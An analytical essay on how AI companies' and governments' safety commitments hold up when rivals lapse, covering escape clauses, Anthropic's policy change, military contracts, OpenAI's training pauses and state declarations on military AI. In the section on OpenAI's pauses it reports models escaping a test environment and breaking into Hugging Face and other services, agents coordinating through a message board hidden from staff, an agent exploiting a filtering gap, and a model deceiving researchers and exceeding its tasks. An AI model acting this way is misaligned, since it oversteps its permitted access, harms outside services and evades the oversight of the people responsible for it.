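Suppose five companies, A to E, each have a clause like OpenAI's, and their safeguards can be scored from 0 to 100. A, B, C and D score 90. E releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 60.

If everyone can see the scores, A to D may each drop to 61, just above E. The average then falls from 84 to about 61, even though all four have followed their clauses. The decline stops there because E has no weaker rival that would let it use its clause, and the others can't go below 61. A clause that requires a company to stay stricter than its weakest rival therefore sets a floor just above that rival's score.

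Now suppose E returns to 90. A's clause only requires it to be stricter than its weakest rival, and B, C and D are all at 61, so A need only rise to 62. B, C and D can each cite the other three companies in the same way, even though the original reason for relaxing is gone.

In practice, nobody can see the scores. OpenAI's review of rivals relies partly on public evidence of their safeguards, and companies keep much of their security secret so that attackers can't study it. Suppose each company therefore rates its rivals 10% below their true scores, and the companies take turns moving to one point above the lowest rating they give a rival.

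| Move | Company | Weakest rival's true score | The company's estimate | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60 | 54 | 55 |
| 2 | B | 55 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| 3 | C | 50.5 | 45.5 | 46.5 |
| 4 | D | 46.5 | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| 5 | E | 42.8 | 38.5 | 39.5 |

After a second round the lowest score is about 27, and the decline levels off near 10. At every step the company believes it is stricter than its weakest rival, though it has just become the weakest.

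Companies can underestimate their weakest rival's safeguards even if their estimates are right on average. Each company looks for the weakest of its four rivals, and the lowest of four uncertain estimates is usually too low. If all four rivals are at the same true level and the typical error is 5 points, the weakest will appear to be about 5 points below that level. Overestimates don't cancel this out, because a rival that looks stricter than it is gives no company a reason to raise its safeguards.

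OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation could prevent most of this erosion if the company applied it strictly, and outside evaluators with access to several companies could supply the evidence. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise might also help, depending on how companies calculate that risk.

### When every company makes the marginal risk argument

Suppose each careful company has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster, and a careless rival has a 5% chance. With four careful companies and one careless one, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 5.4%, assuming the risks are independent. If one careful company relaxes its safeguards and its own risk rises to 1%, the combined risk rises to about 6.2%. The company can describe this increase as modest and point out that most of the risk still comes from the careless rival, which is five times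 as likely to cause a disaster.

If all four companies relax, the total risk is 8.7%. Each has made its own system ten times as dangerous, and together they have raised the total risk by more than half. The argument also becomes easier to make as more companies use it. The first company to relax raises the total by about a sixth, but the last raises it by only about a tenth, because the baseline has gone up. If "meaningfully" means a large percentage increase, the condition is weakest when everybody is relaxing.

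The argument works much better for deliberate misuse. Somebody who wants help with a chemical weapon will look for the least protected model that is good enough. If E's model is as capable as A's and refuses nothing, A's refusals won't stop that person. A is then right that its safeguards add little, and so are B, C and D. All four could drop their safeguards without making the attack more likely that day. But if E then fixes its model, or a government takes it off the market, the attacker can go to any of the other four. If they had kept their safeguards, fixing or removing E's model would have solved the problem. A calculation of today's marginal risk leaves out how much each company's safeguards may matter once E's unprotected model is gone.

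Anthropic's main argument in February was instead that the world could become less safe if careful developers fell behind. This would be true even if their looser safeguards added some risk. The worry is reasonable, but every company can have it. Most developers probably believe they are more responsible than their competitors. If five of them each relax their safeguards to keep the least responsible one from winning, at most one can be right that it is the most careful.

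The marginal risk argument also assumes that a company's safeguards don't affect its rivals' safeguards. Amodei (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because job candidates, and sometimes customers, reward them. He considers these effects very strong, and tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices decided their choice. If he is right, a company that tightens its safeguards lowers the risk from its rivals' models as well as its own, and one that relaxes them probably raises both. A marginal risk analysis that counts only the company's own models would then understate the harm of relaxing safeguards. Amodei grants that competition can also lower standards, and does not estimate which effect is larger.

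### The dispute over version 3

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, defended it in a post. According to Williams and Freund, he stressed how much effort the existing protections had taken and argued that the highest security level on a widely used scale from the research organisation RAND isn't currently possible. He also thought sufficient regulation was unlikely. Another argument for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could mean expensive safeguards or a pause.

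Some evidence supports that last argument. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Crossing the threshold would have required it to make a full case that it had dealt with the dangers of a misaligned model. Two weeks later, version 3 removed the threshold. This is consistent with Karnofsky's view that the old rules were producing strained judgements, but equally with the suspicion that Anthropic removed the threshold because a model was about to cross it.

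Some of the critics had taken the pause commitment to be binding and complained that Anthropic had let people think so. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic did not correct the impression. Karnofsky called the old commitments "implied", while others insist they were stronger. The documents mostly support the critics. The policy opened with the commitment for more than a year, and even the changelog of version 3.0 refers to a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The footnote did make the commitment conditional, but it was reasonable to rely on the policy's first sentence.

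Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its pause commitment, but became more positive. They saw three options. Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would give it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add new forms of transparency, which they thought was the best option. They were less worried than others about losing the commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

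They still saw drawbacks. A real pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have pushed governments to act, while a risk report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model will not have the same effect. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They thought it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They also argued that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

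Their three options leave out a smaller commitment that a company could keep whatever its rivals did, such as a pause of fixed length. Anthropic later showed that it could do something like that. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, nine months after it dropped the pause commitment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January. Defenders of version 3 can fairly say that Anthropic paused without a pledge to do so, but outside the situations in the policy's appendix, such a pause is left to the company's discretion. Nobody could have counted on this one in advance, and a competitor deciding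 whether to hold back its own model can't count on another.

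## What AI companies did when rivals moved ahead

If rivals' breaches erode safety commitments, companies would usually loosen a commitment after a rival has, and would often cite the rival as the reason. No other explanation would fit the change as well. The record from 2023 to 2026 supports this account less than would be expected from models of AI races, though the record is short and the companies wrote much of it themselves.

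### Compliance with the White House and Seoul pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. It checks the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 against each indicator, counting only what they had published about themselves by the end of 2024. A company that did the work but published nothing about it therefore got no credit.

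OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%). Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst at protecting the files that make up a trained model, where the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points.

The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. These companies are among one another's closest competitors, so their high scores might suggest that competition had not yet worn the pledge down. But the scores could also be high because these companies have the most staff to write documents, and because parts of the pledge fit the other signatories badly. Wang and colleagues point out, for example, that some of the companies that promised to guard model files barely develop models.

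Companies' poor scores on guarding model files are very unlikely to be a response to rivals' lapses, because a company can't see how well a rival protects its files. Security teams have good reason not to publish their methods, the work is expensive, and nobody checks it. Any of these is a better explanation for the scores.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' written frameworks under the Seoul commitments, not the companies' conduct. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. A company that adopted the best practices already present across the twelve would have scored 52%. Companies also report on their own progress. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said in a progress update that it remained committed to the promises it made at Bletchley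 and Seoul.

These studies can't show whether compliance fell after a company broke its commitments, because each checked compliance only once. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they had done to meet each part of a pledge, for example six months after making it. Regular reports would have made the question much easier to answer.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document that reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google said that it had tested the model, that the release was experimental, and that the card would follow. It published a short card about three weeks later. That August, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, and Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

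On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need one.

OpenAI had a better defence than Google. The White House pledge covers only models more powerful than any already on the market, and OpenAI had stronger models for difficult reasoning. Google's new model was at or near the top of most public rankings. Google called it experimental, but the pledge has no exemption for experimental models, and the public was already using this one.

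Rivals had done similar things first. In February OpenAI had released its research agent, deep research, about three weeks before publishing its safety document, the same delay as Google's. Neither company mentioned the other. Critics at the time mostly blamed haste and money. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports accusations that OpenAI was lowering its standards to release faster and publishing its safety reports late. It also mentions a court brief in which twelve former employees argued that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut even more corners to satisfy investors, regardless of what Google did.

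The day after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI published the framework that contains its escape clause. The clause could have served as an excuse for copying a rival, but OpenAI didn't use it. It said instead that its usual practice did not apply to this model.

### Military work

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise from its principles on 4 February 2025. The executives who announced the change, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

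Rivals had moved first in this case. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted an explicit ban on military uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic announced it would supply Claude to them through the contractor Palantir. But the competition Google described was mainly between countries, and no other AI company had broken a promise to Google. Money explains Google's decision at least as well as its rivals' moves do. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

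Anthropic had never promised to stay out of military work, but it insisted that the government not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. xAI had accepted that standard for its own models, but Anthropic refused. In late February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage American systems.

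Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, many people took this to mean that OpenAI was somewhat willing to look past Anthropic's restrictions, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, insists that the same two principles apply.

The main difference is who decides what the limits mean. OpenAI's agreement allowed any lawful use and tied the limits largely to existing law and policy, which a government can change. A few days later Altman admitted that the company had rushed, and OpenAI amended the agreement to spell out the limit on domestic surveillance. If the limits work as Altman says, OpenAI adopted its rival's restraint while taking its business, but if they don't, it undercut a safety commitment while a government was punishing a competitor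 for keeping it. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true because they can't see how the military uses the models.

The label rests on two laws, and two courts have disagreed about it. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. If the ruling survives, a company that keeps the technical means to enforce its own limits will be at a disadvantage in defence work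 against one that leaves enforcement to the customer.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the same week that it refused the Pentagon. It could have made the marginal risk argument in both cases, since the Pentagon could buy a model elsewhere, and did. One difference is that Anthropic's two limits on military use resemble an absolute obligation. A company that thinks it wrong to help with mass surveillance has the same reason to refuse whether or not a competitor agrees to help. A pause is closer to an interdependent obligation such as disarmament. The military limits were also easier to keep in practice, because Anthropic only had to refuse, while the old policy called for security measures it wasn't sure anybody could build.

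### OpenAI pauses alone

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased one, when they escaped from a closed test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, which they had identified as a possible source of material for completing the test, and into four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the company's AI agents had been cooperating for months beforehand by leaving notes on a message board that its staff did not know about.

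OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July and brought it back with restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the newest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level and, on 7 August, paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August and released Astra on 3 September.

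When OpenAI paused some of its AI training, no rival had promised to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that when OpenAI explained its pause four days later, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

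Anthropic slowed down a little after its own models broke into outside systems during tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the set-up of some training environments and suspended non-essential training, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). These steps are compatible with the company's claim that its strongest models needed no pause.

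The second pause began in September. On the 20th, an OpenAI agent assigned to look things up found a gap in the filtering of internet address requests and used it to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI judged the incident less serious than July's but still paused training, evaluation and tool use for its latest models. It said it would start a new run instead of resuming the affected one. It expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

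On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so withholding it meant giving up a product that customers would have paid for.

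These pauses had limits. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports OpenAI's published figures on its computing. In the week after 7 August, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number working on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing in the analysis and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction slowed work on the most dangerous model, as intended, but hardly slowed OpenAI's work overall.

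OpenAI could also shelve GPT-6.1 more easily than most companies could. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two cheaper models a few days before the decision, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. In August, though, OpenAI had written of great cost and delays to its frontier research. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a later company post in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the pause in training and evaluation carried a competitive cost.

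### Which causes fit

The first four cases in the table below are commitments or practices that a company loosened, and the last four are restraints that a company kept or tightened.

| Case | Had a rival done it first? | Did the company cite a rival? | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google removes its weapons pledge, February 2025 | Yes, several | Only "global competition" in general | Defence contracts and a change of political mood |
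| Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, March 2025 | Yes, OpenAI | No | Haste to release |
| GPT-4.1 without a safety document, April 2025 | Yes, Google | No | Haste, and a narrow reading of the promise |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | No breach that it named | Yes, as a future possibility | Safeguards too hard to build alone |
| Anthropic keeps its two military limits, February 2026 | xAI had given way | No | The company's own principles |
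| OpenAI's first pause, July and August 2026 | No | No | A break-in and its own capability threshold |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | No | No | Another escape |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No | No | Failed safety tests |

The second column is weaker evidence than it looks. If a company has five serious rivals that each make a major release every two months on average, and the releases fall at random, there is about a 92% chance that at least one came in the 30 days before any given date. Almost any lapse will therefore come soon after a competitor's release, so the order of events alone can't show that the release caused the lapse.

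The companies' own explanations are not reliable either, because they can overstate or understate the role of competition. A company that has publicly given up a safeguard would rather blame its rivals than admit it was saving money, while one that has quietly skipped a safety report because a rival was about to overtake it has good reason to give a technical excuse. Competition may therefore have contributed more to the undocumented releases of 2025 than the companies admitted. But competition is a separate cause from a rival breaking its commitments, since Google would have felt pressure to release Gemini quickly even if OpenAI had published every report on time.

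Political pressure, as well as safety, may help explain OpenAI's pauses. TechSpot notes that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action just over a week before the August announcement, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes a push in Congress for an "AI Kill Switch" bill. But OpenAI had restricted its systems on 20 July, well before Sanders's threat, so the threat can explain the publicity better than the pause. The White House was not demanding a pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra. In September President Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

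Pressure from employees is a more plausible contributing cause. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would leave if there was no pause. A shortage of computing power may also have made slowing down easier. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra led OpenAI to stop new sign-ups for its $200 subscription in September. Demand for Astra can't explain the July pause, because it was not yet on sale.

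OpenAI had also made a promise in its framework about models at the Critical level, and it kept that promise by restricting Astra. Its July pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 went further, since a Critical rating had not forced either decision.

OpenAI's conduct so far does not support Williams and Freund's fear that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. In May 2026, three months after Anthropic's change, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The rewrite it announced in August didn't cite a rival either. Google DeepMind and Meta had less to loosen because their frameworks were already worded so that they could do less without revising them.

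Anthropic's 30 November pause came two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, so restraint may have spread a little. But Anthropic gave its own security reasons, and the order of events doesn't prove that one company influenced another, for better or worse.

### Is the rule of testing before release dying?

Of the four signs that a rule is lapsing, what companies say when they break it is the most useful here. In 2025 neither Google nor OpenAI argued that developers need not test their models or report the results. Google said its model was experimental, and OpenAI said its model was not at the frontier. Under the Nicaragua judgment, claiming an exception to a rule confirms the rule. By that standard both excuses support the rule, but only weakly, because a company decides for itself which of its models are experimental.

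When xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report in July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. xAI published a report the following month. Competitors who thought the rule no longer applied would have had no reason to complain and every reason to quietly do the same. Breaking the rule brought only bad publicity and some angry letters, but California, New York and the European Union have since written parts of it into law.

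Compliance also returned. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, published when the company released the model, describes an alignment test (a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend) that a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff may use it. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September would move this check from a model's release to its training. Governments similarly widened the ban on poison gas after Iraq broke it.

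A company can still follow this rule while setting itself a very low standard. OpenAI wrote the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and only its own staff know how close the model came to passing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

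The older promise to keep AI out of weapons looks much weaker by the same signs. Google openly deleted it and argued that doing so was right. Some employees and human rights groups objected, but no government that mattered to Google did, and the company soon had a Pentagon contract. Among the large American developers, only Anthropic suffered in 2026, because it kept a limit that the US government wanted it to drop.

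## State commitments on military and frontier AI

Governments helped decide which weapons limits AI companies kept. They have also made their own promises about military AI and the most capable civilian models. Almost all of these are political declarations, like the Bletchley Declaration, but under international law a public statement can sometimes bind the government that makes it.

### When a public statement binds a state

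As the ICJ (1974) recounted, France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972. Australia and New Zealand sued in 1973, and that June the Court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on either country during the case. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and carried out two more series of tests. During 1974 its president and ministers announced several times, including at a press conference and in a speech to the UN, that France would move its testing underground. Australia's Attorney-General told the judges that the first of these announcements was not "a firm, explicit and binding undertaking".

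By nine votes to six, the Court held that the announcements, taken together, were binding. Australia already had the promise it wanted, so the judges had nothing left to decide. In the central passage, reprinted in Thomas Franck's *Word made law* (1975), they reasoned that a state is bound if it makes a public declaration intending to be bound, and that this requires "nothing in the nature of a quid pro quo". Critics have suspected that the judges found a promise because it spared them from ruling on whether the tests were lawful and perhaps being ignored again.

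France kept its promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although China continued its own atmospheric tests. France had asked for nothing in return, so its promise did not depend on what other states did. But the promise was narrow. When France resumed underground tests in the Pacific in 1995, New Zealand returned to the International Court of Justice, which ruled by twelve votes to three that its 1974 judgment covered only atmospheric tests.

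In 2006 the International Law Commission turned the case law into ten Guiding Principles. A declaration can create a legal duty if a state makes it publicly and shows that it wants to be bound. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can make one orally or in writing, and can address it to the whole world. The terms must be "clear and specific", and any doubt about their scope counts in the state's favour. The state may not revoke the declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms in the declaration about ending it, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

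Few statements have passed this test. In 1975 the president of Mali told a journalist that his government would accept a mediation commission's ruling on its border with what is now Burkina Faso, even if the line ran through Mali's capital. The Court held in 1986 that he had not bound Mali, because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement but had not. In 2005 Rwanda's justice minister told a UN meeting that the country would shortly withdraw its reservations to human rights treaties. The Court found this statement too general to be binding, partly because the minister gave no timetable.

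A state that makes a binding unilateral promise has weaker legal grounds than a treaty party for abandoning its commitment when a rival breaks one. It can't suspend the promise over another party's breach, because the promise has no other parties. It would have to show a fundamental change of circumstances, which courts hardly ever accept, or have written a condition into the promise, as Russia did in its missile moratorium after the INF Treaty. The doctrine covers only states, so it doesn't make AI companies' pledges binding.

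### What the AI declarations promise

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI* quotes the State Department describing it as "non-legally binding guidelines". That description is enough to make it non-binding, because a declaration's legal force depends on whether the state intended to be bound. The wording is also too vague to bind anyone. In the text reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the endorsing governments agree that states "should take appropriate measures" to ensure responsible development and use. An endorsing state that fielded a targeting system after one afternoon of testing could reply that an afternoon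 was appropriate, and nobody could point to a sentence it had broken.

The February version also contained a sentence on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but it was not in the version that governments endorsed that November.

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. Beijing published a similar account. Both presidents had the authority to bind their countries, but a court would probably find no obligation, because affirming a need is weaker than promising to meet it and doubt counts in the state's favour. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they "will maintain human control and involvement" in such decisions. This is closer to a promise, although the three governments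 presented it as a description of their existing policy.

Even an undertaking would leave open what human control means. It could mean a president weighing the evidence, or a duty officer pressing a button on a computer's instruction. A broad definition might also cover the Soviet system Perimeter, which could pass the launch decision to a few officers in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

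A government can write a clear unilateral promise when it wants to, as China did in 1964 when it declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. American officials have often doubted China's intentions, but not the wording of its pledge. Other states have better reason to distrust a vague promise. When the nuclear powers offered assurances to countries without nuclear weapons in 1995, those countries were sceptical, and the Commission later remarked that the content of the statements justified their scepticism.

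### Who endorsed, and who stayed away

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. A separate series on civilian AI began at Bletchley.

| Document | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 countries | Yes | Yes |
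| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 countries by March 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 countries | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 countries | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Ministerial statement, Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes |
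| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |

The Political Declaration gathered support fairly quickly. *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* (Vergun) reported 47 endorsing states in November 2023, and *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024) counted 54 by the following March, when the endorsing states planned three working groups. China and Russia did not endorse it.

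The REAIM summits have since lost support. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed its document on the day. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, counted 40 a few weeks later and noted that it was the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China supported. It was unclear whether a fourth summit would be held. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. It includes Ukraine, although Ukraine probably has as much use for autonomous drones as any country, but not Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania or Poland, which had just left the landmine treaty.

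At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". A year later, the New Delhi Declaration again won broad support, largely because it committed its signatories to little.

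The United States endorsed three of the four documents that China endorsed, and three of the four that China did not. If each government's restraint depended on its rival's, their endorsements should have matched more often. A change of president explains the pattern better, since the Biden administration endorsed all five documents of its time and the Trump administration one of three. Eight documents with different contents are weak evidence, but there is no sign in them that Washington was following Beijing. Delegates at A Coruña also told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements.

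### Rivals as a reason

Officials nevertheless often cite their rivals. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an independent body created by the US Congress, advised against joining a ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Pentagon held that "the risks of not moving fast enough" outweighed those of imperfectly aligned systems. Its dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons began soon afterwards. The administration also objects to international rules on principle. Its technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

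There are reasonable arguments against the United States accepting a treaty limit on AI weapons. The laws of war already apply to every weapon, whatever software it runs. The Pentagon publishes a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so its critics at least know what it claims to do. China and Russia publish much less. American courts, journalists and Congress would help enforce a treaty limit, but the United States has no reason to expect the same scrutiny in Russia or China.

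In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged countries, especially major ones, to refrain from "seeking absolute military advantage". Its 2023 proposals on governing AI opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, by which it chiefly meant American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China has reason to be suspicious of rules drafted by the government imposing those restrictions. Unlike the United States, China has also supported a legal ban on some autonomous weapons. But its 2018 definition covered only weapons that, among other things, would be impossible to switch off. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely constrain China.

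Russia mainly argues that new rules are unnecessary. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russian diplomats said existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier Russian paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and defence interests. Russia can also point out that the Dutch did not invite it to the first REAIM summit, after its invasion of Ukraine, and that it had no part in drafting the texts it is asked to respect. Russia also shares the fear of being left behind. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world", and that nobody should have a monopoly.

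Each government says, in effect, that it can't accept limits its competitors reject. This is a good argument against only some limits. An army that requires a human to approve every shot may react too slowly to beat an enemy whose drones need no approval. But testing software, training operators and being able to switch off a malfunctioning weapon mainly protect an army's own soldiers, so it should do these things whatever the enemy does. Similarly, a company that pays for its own accidents has no reason to copy a careless rival. Most of the measures in the Political Declaration benefit the side that adopts them in this way, so a rival's absence was never a strong reason to stay out.

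### Refusals, and breaches that nobody can see

A state that declines to join a summit declaration has not broken a commitment and, like a company that never made a pledge, has no promise to return to. Refusal is a more common problem than violation for AI commitments between states, and the doctrines on retaliation hardly apply to it. Other states may not take countermeasures, because there is no wrongful act to stop, and they can't suspend a treaty that the refusing state never joined. They can only use persuasion or retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts.

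A state that endorsed one of these texts could still ignore it, and the others would struggle to notice. States can count missile silos by satellite and detect nuclear fallout with sensors, but a drone steered by a person looks the same as one steering itself. A software update can also switch the same aircraft from one mode to the other overnight.

Suppose a state examines video and wreckage from 1,000 enemy drone strikes. Its analysts correctly flag 80% of the strikes that no human approved, but they also wrongly flag 10% of those that a human did approve, for instance because jamming cut the radio link in the last few seconds. If the enemy keeps its promise that a human will approve every strike, the analysts flag 100 strikes. If the enemy instead lets software choose the target in 5% of strikes, they flag 135, of which 40 are correct and 95, or about 70%, are mistakes. But an enemy that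 never cheated would also produce 135 flags if the analysts' error rate were 13.5% instead of 10%, so a government that retaliated on this evidence would be guessing that the enemy had broken its promise.

A state may not know whether its own people took part in a decision. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli army replied that its analysts had to check each target independently. If the officers were right, it is hard to say whether a human decided on any of those strikes, even though a human approved them all. A log would record the approval whether or not a human had made the decision.

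Responding in kind to a rival's breach makes even less sense for nuclear weapons. If the United States learned that China had given software the power to launch, doing the same would add a second way to start a war by accident. Human control over nuclear weapons therefore depends mostly on each government's own interest in avoiding a mistaken launch, so it should survive a rival's breach better than most commitments. But a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders in a first strike, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter, might automate further whether or not its rivals had.

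### Geneva

The governments that stay away from summits take part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. These talks have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members, including the United States, China and Russia. Members add rules in separate protocols, one of which banned blinding laser weapons in 1995.

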